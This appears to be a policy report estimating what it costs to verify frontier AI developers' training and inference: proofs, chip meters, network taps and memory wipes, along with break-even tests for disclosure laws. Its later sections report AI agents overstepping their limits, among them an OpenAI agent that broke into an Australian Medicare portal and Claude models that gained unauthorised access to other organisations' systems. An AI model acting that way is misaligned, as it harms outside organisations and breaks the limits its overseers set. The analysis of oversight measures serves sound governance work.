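Hashing interrupts training and accounted for most of the added time. Larger blocks need less hashing, but they take longer to check and let a dishonest company fit its changes into fewer blocks. For the 14-billion-parameter model, checking one of the largest blocks took 122 seconds, longer than training on all 2,048 examples without recording. The job had at least 80 such blocks, so checking them all one after another would take more than two and a half hours. Several machines could share the work, and a customer who checked only four blocks would need about eight minutes.

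At 11%, the reference developer's run would cost an extra $110 million, or 1.1% of the company's annual compute spending. But AFTUNE's percentage comes from fine-tuning jobs that lasted about two minutes, and there are good reasons to expect a different figure for a frontier run.

The added time would probably be a smaller percentage for a larger model. It was lower for the 14-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter one at every block size, because the computation in each layer grows faster than the data that AFTUNE has to hash. However, the default tests used a simple optimiser that stores little data, and frontier developers generally use optimisers with more to save and hash.

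Storage would be a much bigger problem. AFTUNE keeps the values passed between blocks of layers for every token, as well as saved states of the model. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model has 126 layers and passes 16,384 values from each layer to the next for each token. With four layers per block, AFTUNE would store about 2.2 megabytes per token for the forward and backward passes, or 34 million terabytes for the model's 15.6 trillion training tokens. At $100 a terabyte, the disks would cost $3.4 billion, dozens of times as much as the training run.

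A frontier developer would therefore have to keep only the fingerprints of these values and recalculate the values when a checker asked for them. The recalculated values would have to match the fingerprints exactly, so the developer couldn't avoid the cost of reproducible execution by accepting small differences.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-execution normally requires someone to see the model and data, or to trust the hardware that handles them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs.

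To prove a computation, the developer first translates it into a very large set of equations. It fills in every intermediate value and commits to all of them. It then answers random mathematical questions about the committed values, and an error in any equation would almost certainly make an answer wrong. The answers form a proof that the checker can test without learning the values. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time to check such a proof at milliseconds to seconds.

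According to Xia and colleagues, proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, even though the method they cite trains only a small addition to the model. Proofs are slow to produce partly because AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often much larger than those the chips normally handle. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

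Proofs of inference vary even more in speed. In informal tests on tiny models, proving that a particular model had produced a token took over a million times as long as producing it. Xia and colleagues list a faster system that needs about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a newer one from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. They caution that these speeds aren't directly comparable because the systems use different settings.

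A developer may be able to afford proofs that take a million times as much compute as the inference itself if it has to prove only a small random sample. If a checker asks for proof of one token in a billion, the proofs take 0.1% as much compute as inference (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). For the reference developer, which spends about $5 billion a year on inference, that is about $5 million a year. The checker would have a 95% chance of catching a company that falsified 3 billion tokens, or 0.3% of one day's tokens for a model that processes a trillion a day.

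A language model uses all the earlier text in a conversation to choose its next token, so the proof has to cover that text too. With 10,000 earlier tokens, the proof could cost 10,000 times as much, which would raise the total from 0.1% of inference spending to ten times inference spending, or $50 billion a year. To get back to 0.1%, the checker would have to sample only one token in 10 trillion. The company could then falsify about 30 trillion tokens, a month's work, before the chance of catching it reached 95%.

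Some newer systems reduce this cost per token by proving a whole generated text at once. However, the checker gets fewer independent samples for the same money, because all the tokens come from one conversation.

Sampling whole steps doesn't make proofs affordable for training. A step in the reference developer's run costs $10,000, so proving one at 1,000 times that cost would take $10 million. Proving the 300 steps from the earlier example would cost $3 billion, three times as much as the whole run.

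### A target below 10%

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to reduce that cost by also sampling within each step. The developer would commit to six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. When a checker challenged a step, the developer would rerun it on ordinary AI chips and prove only that randomly selected results were correct. If 1% of the numbers in a set were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing every error. The same sampling formula applies, but each sample is one small calculation instead of a $10,000 step.

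The proofs could also include a running total of the operations performed and fail if the total exceeded a declared limit. A regulator could then check the developer's self-reported count without seeing the model's design. Devices that record traffic between the developer's machines would help show that the computation took place on real hardware.

The proposal aims to add less than 10% to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate for conventional proofs was about 500,000 times the original cost. For a $100 million run of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the proposal puts the total added cost at $2 million to $10 million. That total combines measurements on small systems with a target for software that doesn't exist yet.

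| Cost | Measured on small systems | Used in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible execution | 1.6–8.2% | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 1.6–3.3% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing parameters | Not measured | Under 0.1% |
| **Total** | **3.2–11.5%** | **About 2–10%** |
| **For the $1 billion run** | **$32–115 million** | **$20–100 million** |

The top of the range is slightly above 10% with the measured hashing cost instead of the hoped-for one. If the developer already used reproducible software for its own purposes, it would pay only for the hashing, which would cost $5 million to $33 million.

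The storage figure is probably too low for a check of the whole run. It covers the parameters from only the latest 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. Being able to check any step of a 100,000-step run would require either a way to rebuild old states or 1,000 times as much storage, which would cost $8.1 million at $100 a terabyte.

A larger uncertainty is how developers divide the work among chips. The estimate assumes a common arrangement in which making communication reproducible adds little overhead. Developers of very large models often also split individual layers across several chips, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the reproducible settings available for this reduce communication speed by 64–89%. They propose writing new software to avoid this slowdown. Long texts also make reproducible training slower, adding 23–82% to the time for one part of the backward pass.

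The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems, including how to extend the design to mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both important in current frontier systems. They think a working prototype is possible in about three years. The riskiest step is to prove the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. If that turned out to be fundamentally impossible, they would have to rethink the whole protocol.

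## Monitoring hardware on chips and data-centre networks

Repeating or proving a sample of a training run only checks work that the developer has declared. Rival states would also want evidence about everything else the chips did, and neither would accept the other's logs or software. Researchers have proposed collecting that evidence with sealed meters attached to the chips, or with taps that copy the traffic on a data centre's cables. Most published costs are design estimates, and the few measurements come from small tests.

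Many of the estimates are given as a share of the cost of building a data centre. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that a group of 256 chips costs about $12 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. At $2 per chip-hour, the reference developer's $10 billion a year pays for about 570,000 chips running all year. At Cankaya's cost per chip, data centres for that many chips would cost about $27 billion to build.

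### A sealed counter for each chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a chip meter in detail. A small "guarantee processor" sits on the path by which data enters and leaves an AI chip, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the meter where rival states have no inspector they all trust. Every party could examine the meter's open design, and it could confirm that a model took fewer than a set number of operations without revealing the exact count.

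Counting the operations across many chips takes four steps:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts operations as the chip works, for example by reading the chip's ordinary performance counters.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to the data, with the number of operations each has performed.
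4. The receiving chip's guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already in the log, it keeps the higher number.

Listing each chip's operations separately in the log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a running total, A would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and report 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

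Each entry is about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips is roughly 30 megabytes. For the 230,000 chips in the reference developer's main run, the log would be about 7 megabytes. Sending it with every gigabyte of data would increase network traffic by 0.7%, and the run would slow down by less than that if the network had spare capacity. Data from outside the cluster also needs an entry, and an auditor may have to confirm where the data came from, which adds staff time.

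### What the chip hardware would cost

The metering circuits would be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate for a different design by James Petrie. In that design, many small blocks spread across the chip track a usage allowance that shrinks with each computation. Ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would use fewer than 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or under 0.5%. Ansari puts the overhead at less than 1% of the chip's area. If the blocks replaced circuits that do useful work and made every chip 0.5% slower, they would cost the reference developer $50 million a year. Making the chip slightly larger would probably cost less.

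This estimate doesn't cover a guarantee processor that handles all of a chip's traffic. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how much such a processor would slow the chip down. But Petrie and Aarne roughly calculated the computing power needed to encrypt the traffic, which is one of the guarantee processor's tasks. The last column of the table assumes that encryption slows all the reference developer's chips by the same percentage.

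| Traffic to encrypt | Share of an H100's computing power | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| To the rest of the server and the wider network | 0.5% | $50 million |
| To neighbouring chips over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections | 3% | $300 million |
| To the chip's own memory | 11% | $1.1 billion |

The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because separate circuits, which many network cards already contain, could encrypt the traffic. The size of the enclosure also affects the cost. If it contains the chip's memory, as Petrie and colleagues propose, traffic to that memory doesn't need encryption. If it contains a whole rack, traffic between the rack's chips doesn't need encryption either.

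However, larger enclosures make repairs harder. At the failure rate Erben and colleagues reported for large clusters, a rack of 72 chips would have about 13 hardware failures a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that technicians don't have to open the enclosure. Each 1% of chips kept as spares would cost the reference developer up to $100 million a year.

An enclosure that only reveals tampering is enough to verify past work. To enforce limits on future work, Petrie and Aarne would also have the enclosure permanently disable the chip if it detected tampering. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, the reference developer would lose about 570 chips, worth roughly $18 million including their share of servers and networking.

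### How long a redesign would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Even if the reference developer paid the full $100 million over five years, each year's share would be 0.2% of its annual compute spending.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne expect chip makers to need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites another estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years for the chips to spread widely. Replacing a part such as the network card could take two to four years if the new part fitted easily into existing systems.

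If a rule applied only to new chips, developers could keep using their old ones until they wore out. An immediate ban on chips without meters would be far more expensive. Cankaya attributes about two-thirds of a data centre's cost to hardware, which comes to $18 billion for the reference developer's chips and surrounding equipment. If that hardware were on average halfway through its life, a ban would cost its owners up to $9 billion, less any proceeds from selling it for other uses.

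### Trusted execution environments

Some chips can already provide part of this evidence through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that hides data and software from whoever operates the machine. The chip can also sign a record of the software loaded into it. Petrie and Aarne think this may be secure enough for domestic regulation, but probably not for states that distrust each other and physically control their own chips.

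The protection can slow chips down considerably. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, data must pass through an encrypted holding area on its way to and from the chip. Cankaya says this causes a measurable slowdown but gives no figure. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt data as it moves, if the rest of the server supports it.

The news site gentic.news reported a 61% drop in performance when Blackwell chips ran a large language model, Qwen3.5 397B, in protected mode. The mode disabled a feature that sends the same data to several chips at once. If the drop means 61% fewer tokens per second, the reference developer would need about 2.6 times as many chips to serve the same customers, and its inference spending would rise from $5 billion to $12.8 billion a year.

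That result comes from one model running on one piece of serving software, so it is a poor guide to the average slowdown. A model small enough to run on a single chip wouldn't need the disabled feature. Each 1% slowdown of inference costs the reference developer about $50 million a year, although part of this may belong in the baseline because the developer would bear it anyway to protect against theft.

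### Taps on the cables

Taps don't require new AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The tap copies the traffic and calculates fingerprints of it, as in the commitments used to check training runs. The other state receives only the fingerprints, and the developer keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick some fingerprints and demand the data that matches them.

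Cankaya estimated the cost of taps at three places in the network. The table applies the estimates to data centres costing $27 billion and spreads the purchase cost over five years.

| Connections tapped | Share of data-centre cost | Purchase price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | 0.01% | $2.7 million | $0.5 million |
| To storage | 0.3–0.5% | $80–134 million | $16–27 million |
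| Between chips, sampled at random | 0.2–1.5% | $54–400 million | $11–80 million |

Taps on a data centre's connections to the outside world are cheap because a model's answers are small compared with the data its chips exchange. Cankaya calculates that 256 chips serving a DeepSeek model would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, they would send out 0.77 gigabits a second, which an ordinary network card can easily handle. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, Cankaya allows for 100 times the expected traffic and budgets for 150 processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

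Taps on the connections to storage would show when the chips load a model or read training data. Cankaya puts their cost at 0.3–0.5% in the main estimate but 0.6–0.75% in an appendix. The component prices in the appendix total $35,000–$60,000 per 256 chips, which supports the lower range.

*Between chips.* A group of 256 chips can exchange about 200 terabits a second with other groups, far too much to record. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre to divert a little of the light, then using a switch to pick one fibre at a time at random. The parts cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2% of the group's price. Tapping connections within a group costs more because many of them use transceivers that don't work well with splitters. Choosing suitable transceivers during construction adds about 0.1% to the data centre's cost, while replacing them later adds about 1%. These estimates exclude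 copper cables inside racks, which splitters can't tap.

Tapping all three places would cost $27 million to $108 million a year, or about 0.3% to 1.1% of the reference developer's compute spending. Similar equipment already monitors stock exchanges, but Cankaya recommends a prototype to test how well it would work in AI data centres. Splitters weaken the signal on the original cable, so they may cause more connection failures. If those failures slowed all the developer's chips by 0.1%, they would cost $10 million a year, nearly as much as the cheapest taps between chips.

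The estimates also leave out guards and inspections. Staffing one guard post around the clock would cost $438,000 a year, assuming $50 an hour. Five posts at each of ten sites would cost about $22 million a year, over 40 times the annual cost of the taps on outside connections.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The fingerprints show that the developer hasn't changed its records, but they don't show what the computation was. To check that, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes re-running a random sample in a small, isolated group of computers inside the data centre. The group would have at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set would receive the same data and repeat the same computation. The result would leave the group only if every set produced the same one.

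Cankaya thinks three racks might be enough. At 72 chips per rack and $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $3.8 million a year per site. If the reference developer's chips were spread evenly over ten sites, the total would be $38 million a year, or 0.4% of its compute spending.

The three racks all repeat the same work, so together they can check only as much as one rack can compute. One rack has about 0.13% as many chips as one of the ten sites. It could still check many samples at a site that answers millions of requests a day, and a few hundred random checks are enough to catch cheating that affects 1% of the work. Repeating 1% of all computation three times would take 3% of the developer's compute, or $300 million a year. Making the results reproducible would add to the cost if the developer didn't already do so.

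Storing the original data could cost more than fingerprinting it. At full load, the 256 chips in Cankaya's example produce about 3,000 terabytes of outgoing traffic a year, which would require $300,000 of disks to store at $100 a terabyte. If the reference developer used half its chips for inference and kept a year of traffic, it would need about $340 million of disks, or $68 million a year over five years. Keeping only 30 days of traffic would reduce this to less than $6 million a year. Compression would lower the cost further, because most of the 250 bytes per token are repetitive formatting.

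### Wiping memory

Inspectors may also want to check that a machine isn't storing undeclared data. They can have it fill all its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value they provide, then request the contents of random locations. If the machine returns the numbers faster than it could recalculate them, it must have stored them, which leaves almost no room for anything else. The machine can't do its normal work during this process.

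samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes early experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design. The result has been summarised as 24 hours to wipe a rack, but the company did not wipe a whole rack. It filled a 1-terabyte disk, which took about an hour and 35 minutes. The 24-hour figure comes from scaling this up to a system with 15 terabytes of storage, built around Nvidia's GB200 chips.

That is probably longer than a data centre would need. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but slowed to an average of about 160 after its fast section filled up. Newer disks may hold their speed better, and a machine with several disks might be able to fill them all at once. samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one GB200 tray (a removable unit within a rack) without disks. This estimate is also scaled up, from measurements on a server with H200 chips.

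The cost depends on how often the inspectors want a wipe. The table assumes that all the reference developer's chips stop for each one.

| Frequency | 43 minutes, without disks | 24 hours, with disks |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | $300 million a year | Leaves no time for work |
| Every week | $43 million a year | $1.4 billion a year |
| Every 30 days | $10 million a year | $330 million a year |

Weekly wipes would therefore be practical only if the machines had no disks or much faster ones. The developer could keep its disks elsewhere in the data centre, but reloading its models after every wipe would take extra time.

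### Who pays

The chip maker would pay to redesign the chip and manufacture the extra circuits, and would probably recover the cost through higher prices. The data centre's owner would pay for the taps and their installation. Developers that rent their chips might not pay for the taps until their contracts came up for renewal. Slower chips and memory wipes would affect these developers immediately, because they would get less work from the chips they had already rented.

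It is less clear who would pay for the machines that re-run the samples. Each side needs machines it trusts, so governments might buy their own and leave the developer to provide space, power and data.

Installation could cost the owner as much as the equipment if it delayed the opening of a new data centre. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million, or over 5% of its total value. At the same rate, a one-month delay would cost about 0.4% of that value, twice as much as the cheapest taps between chips. Owners could avoid the delay by installing the taps during construction.

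### Plan A and the cost of limits

Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would use network taps, re-running and memory wipes to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. The agreement would slow AI development to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from around 2030 to 2040.

The initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars worldwide and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. For the reference developer's $27 billion of data centres, the increase would be $27 million to $270 million, or $5 million to $54 million a year over five years. This is a design estimate too, and it appears to cover only equipment. Weekly 43-minute memory wipes could nearly double even the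 higher figure.

Plan A's limits on AI development would cost far more than the monitoring. The plan would pause AI progress in the mid-2030s, at roughly the level of top human experts, and restrict the growth of computing power through tradable permits. Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. The monitoring equipment could be used to verify compliance with these limits or with a much looser agreement, so its cost should be counted separately.

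Kokotajlo suggests a milder limit for domestic policy, which would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. The reference developer would have to cut its research compute from $5 billion a year to $2 billion, and its $1 billion training run would take up half of what remained. It could still earn money by using the other $3 billion of compute to serve customers, so it would lose less than $3 billion. But if that compute were worth even 10% less to the developer when serving customers than in research, the limit would cost $300 million a year, more than five times the top estimate for the monitoring equipment.

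Data-centre owners would also risk losing their data centres. Under Plan A, if the deal collapsed, countries would destroy data centres built after the deal so that nobody could use the extra computing power to race ahead. If investors saw a 5% chance of this happening, the expected loss on a $10 billion data centre would be $500 million. Its monitoring hardware would cost $10 million to $100 million.

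## Whether the cost is justified by the benefit

Network taps might cost the reference developer 1% of its annual compute spending, and state paperwork far less. These percentages help show what the company can afford, but whether a rule is justified depends on what it prevents. A quarterly form that nobody reads wastes money even at 0.003% of compute spending, the cost of one employee. A check that used 10% of the developer's compute would cost $1 billion a year. It would still be well worth the cost if it lowered the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, because that reduction is worth $10 billion.

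Small percentages also add up. Twenty duties that each cost 0.05% of compute spending together cost as much as slowing every chip by 1%. Lawmakers who consider the duties one at a time may never look at the total.

### The break-even test

Since the benefits are so hard to measure, it helps to work out how large they would have to be:

> **Fall in annual probability needed** = annual cost ÷ harm avoided

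Suppose a disclosure law costs ten developers $5 million a year each, or $50 million in total. To justify that cost by preventing a $1 billion accident, the law has to lower the annual chance of the accident by 5 percentage points, for example from 8% to 3%. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a reduction of 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000, would be enough.

A stricter regime might cost the same ten developers $250 million each a year, or $2.5 billion in total. For a company of the reference developer's size, $250 million is equivalent to a 2.5% slowdown of all its chips.

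| Annual cost to the industry | $1 billion harm | $100 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5 points | 0.05 points | 0.005 points |
| $2.5 billion | Cannot break even | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |

If a $1 trillion catastrophe has only a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The $2.5 billion regime would then cost more than it saves, even if it eliminated the risk.

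The cost in the formula should include costs to people other than developers. The Institute for Progress, a US innovation policy think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. If CAISI spent half of that on reading and checking disclosures, a law that costs developers $50 million would cost $92 million in total. To break even, it would then have to reduce the probability of a $1 trillion harm by 0.0092 percentage points. Customers also lose something if they have to wait longer for a better model.

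A rule can also pay for itself by making accidents less damaging. If an accident causing $1 billion in damage happened every two years on average, and prompt notices reduced the damage by a tenth, the notices would save an average of $50 million a year even if they prevented no accidents.

### How weakly anyone can estimate the fall

If the annual chance of a catastrophe fell by 0.005 percentage points, from 1% to 0.995%, nobody could confirm it by counting catastrophes. A statistician would need more than 60 million years of records with the requirements, and as many without them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

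The alternative is to multiply guesses. Suppose the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 1%, disclosure reveals a warning sign in 10% of cases, someone acts on the warning 20% of the time, and acting prevents the harm half the time. Disclosure then lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That is twice the reduction needed to justify the $50 million law, but only one twenty-fifth of the reduction needed to justify the $2.5 billion regime. If the annual chance is instead 0.1%, the reduction is 0.001 points, and even the $50 million law costs more than it saves. Experts' estimates of the annual chance differ by far more than a factor of ten.

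Better measurement is unlikely to settle soon whether the benefit justifies the cost. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

The companies' own ratings are no easier to put into the formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its conclusions with claims that various dangers are "low", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, their estimates differ by a factor of 50. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff had argued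 for both ratings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The test is still useful because it shows how much a rule must reduce the risk to justify its cost. If the annual risk is 1%, the $50 million law must remove one two-hundredth of that risk, and the $2.5 billion regime must remove a quarter of it. Supporters of the regime should be able to explain how it would do that.

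### Earlier warning

An early warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and a breach of an Australian government website shows how this can fail. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days.

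OpenAI sent the notice 83 days after the breach. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to send it by August 15, at least 26 days sooner. Such a law would not have shortened the first 54 days if nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach during that time. That would have required better monitoring, which a disclosure law encourages only indirectly.

The government caused much of the remaining delay. A desk staffed day and night to receive incident notices would cost about as much as one data-centre guard post, $438,000 a year, and could have saved most of the nine days. An estimate of what the notices achieve should therefore include government spending on receiving them.

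Saving 26 days would have brought little benefit here. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate data and that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Officials closed the portal and moved the data once they knew. But the vulnerability was still there in September, so anyone else who found it over the summer could have used it. The same delay at a hospital or an electricity company could do far more harm.

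According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, both now in force, would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face and other companies. Assuming these laws give early warning of every serious incident would therefore overstate their benefit.

### Correcting false claims

There is better evidence that outside scrutiny corrects mistakes. In May 2026, METR published its review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about risk. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own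 tests of the model.

A review can also change the reason for believing a claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reason matters to a regulator, since a risk that is low only because models are weak will rise as they improve.

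METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. None of the three reviews overturned the company's overall conclusion, so they are stronger evidence that scrutiny improves the reasoning than that it prevents harm.

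Developers sometimes find their own mistakes while preparing for outside scrutiny. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. If each review cost 10 cents, the reviews cost about $920,000, more than the estimated cost of the staff time needed to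 comply with all three state laws for a year. Counting only staff hours would leave out both this cost and the benefit of finding the mistake.

### Better-aimed rules

Lawmakers can also learn from disclosures where the danger is. Anthropic reported in August that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons hadn't run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, through vendors that often screened them poorly, and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. The Next Web reports that Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse, but lowered its opinion of its February report, which hadn't considered these platforms.

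A lawmaker drafting a rule in February would probably have written it about filters for paying customers, but after August would know to include contractors. Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap, but no rival has published anything comparable.

The August report also shows that a company can change the standard it judges itself by. One of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons risk used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build new weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and Anthropic says its models don't meet the new version. The change may be sensible, but if a law had relied on each company's own thresholds, the change would have weakened it without a vote. Lawmakers can at least notice such changes when companies publish them.

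Better information could also save developers money. If a $50 million reporting law made the government 2 percentage points more likely each year to avoid a useless $2.5 billion rule, the expected saving would cover the law's cost, even if it prevented no catastrophe. IFP worries that governments will adopt such rules in a panic after something goes wrong, and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. But disclosure can also cause the panic. The Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, and it is too early to say whether that law will be well targeted.

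### Secrets and stolen data

Counting staff hours leaves out the risk of revealing trade secrets, which could cost more than the staff time. If disclosure created a 1% annual chance of a leak that cost the reference developer 2% of its revenue, the expected cost would be $3.6 million a year, about eight times the estimated staff cost of the three state laws.

Redaction reduces this risk but makes the report less useful. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have read it the same way. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that were missing from the public version of the August risk report and made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

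IFP considers the commercial risk manageable. It argues that leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general facts about how AI improves, so publishing them would help few competitors, though it makes an exception for recent breakthroughs. It wants companies to share research data voluntarily and the law to cover only matters such as risk management and incidents. This division seems reasonable, but Anthropic evidently disagrees about how much its competitors already know.

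Cotra counts some of what competitors learn from a company's disclosures as a benefit. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share safety methods in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. If one company's monitoring technique prevents accidents at five others, the public gains even though the inventor loses an advantage. But a detailed account of how a company monitors its agents may also reveal how it uses them to do research.

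A government archive of every developer's security plans and dangerous test results would create a security risk, because it would attract spies. Developers would keep their own copies, so the archive would be a second place to steal the records from. If 15 companies each have a 1% annual chance of having their records stolen, and the archive has the same chance of losing everything, each company's risk roughly doubles and a single theft can expose all 15.

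A regulator can reduce this risk by collecting less. Inspectors could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices, or take only fingerprints of the data, as in the proposals for network taps. Both options make it harder to compare companies, and the first takes more travel and staff time. Ordinary confidential filing is probably enough for an incident notice or a statement of who is responsible for safety.

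### Cautious wording and duties that grow

If the risk of a fine leads lawyers to spend 500 hours removing everything specific from a safety framework, complying with the law costs more and readers learn less. But the law isn't the only cause of vagueness, since Cotra's complaint that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify applies largely to what they publish voluntarily.

Regulators could ask for facts, such as the number of days between discovering an incident and reporting it, instead of assurances. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, draw on their experience of environmental and social reporting to recommend standard topics, consistent methods and a regular schedule. They also want companies to decide who a report is for. A benchmark score may help a researcher choose an experiment but mean little to an investor or a lawmaker.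 By their standard, a fact belongs in a report if leaving it out could change a reader's decision. Many pages of a typical compliance document would fail that test, and dropping them would save money. But if the form is rigid, companies may keep reporting on last year's risks.

Critics also worry that a cheap duty will grow into an expensive one. The IFP proposals give them some grounds. They begin with voluntary disclosure, go on to a fully verifiable data centre, and end, 23 recommendations later, with guidelines for international cooperation. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require confidential federal reports on internal use of AI in addition to those the states require. IFP also wants a law requiring companies to publish the documents that describe how their models should behave.

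But that last duty would cost OpenAI and Anthropic very little, since both already publish such documents. Duties can also shrink. New York dropped the audits from its law, the EU's drafters dropped the 75% staffing target, and the federal reporting rule never took effect. Lawmakers could guard against growing duties by giving each one an expiry date and renewing it only if officials could name a decision that the reports influenced. They should also apply the break-even test to each addition, since the fact that a $50 million law is useful doesn't justify a $2.5 billion extension.

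### The burden on smaller firms

If all three state laws applied in full to a company with $500 million in revenue, the estimated $446,000 of staff time would be 0.09% of its revenue, 36 times the reference developer's share of 0.0025%. A year of embedded assessors would cost about $14 million, or 2.8% of the smaller company's revenue, which could deter it from growing past the threshold.

Rules usually use thresholds to spare some developers the cost, and revenue and compute thresholds exempt different developers. A revenue threshold exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little, even if its model is dangerous. A compute threshold would cover that start-up, but it could also cover a university consortium or a volunteer project. The Center for Data Innovation objected to the 2024 federal rule partly because open-source projects often have many informal contributors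 and no clear owner, so nobody can report who possesses the model or how they protect it.

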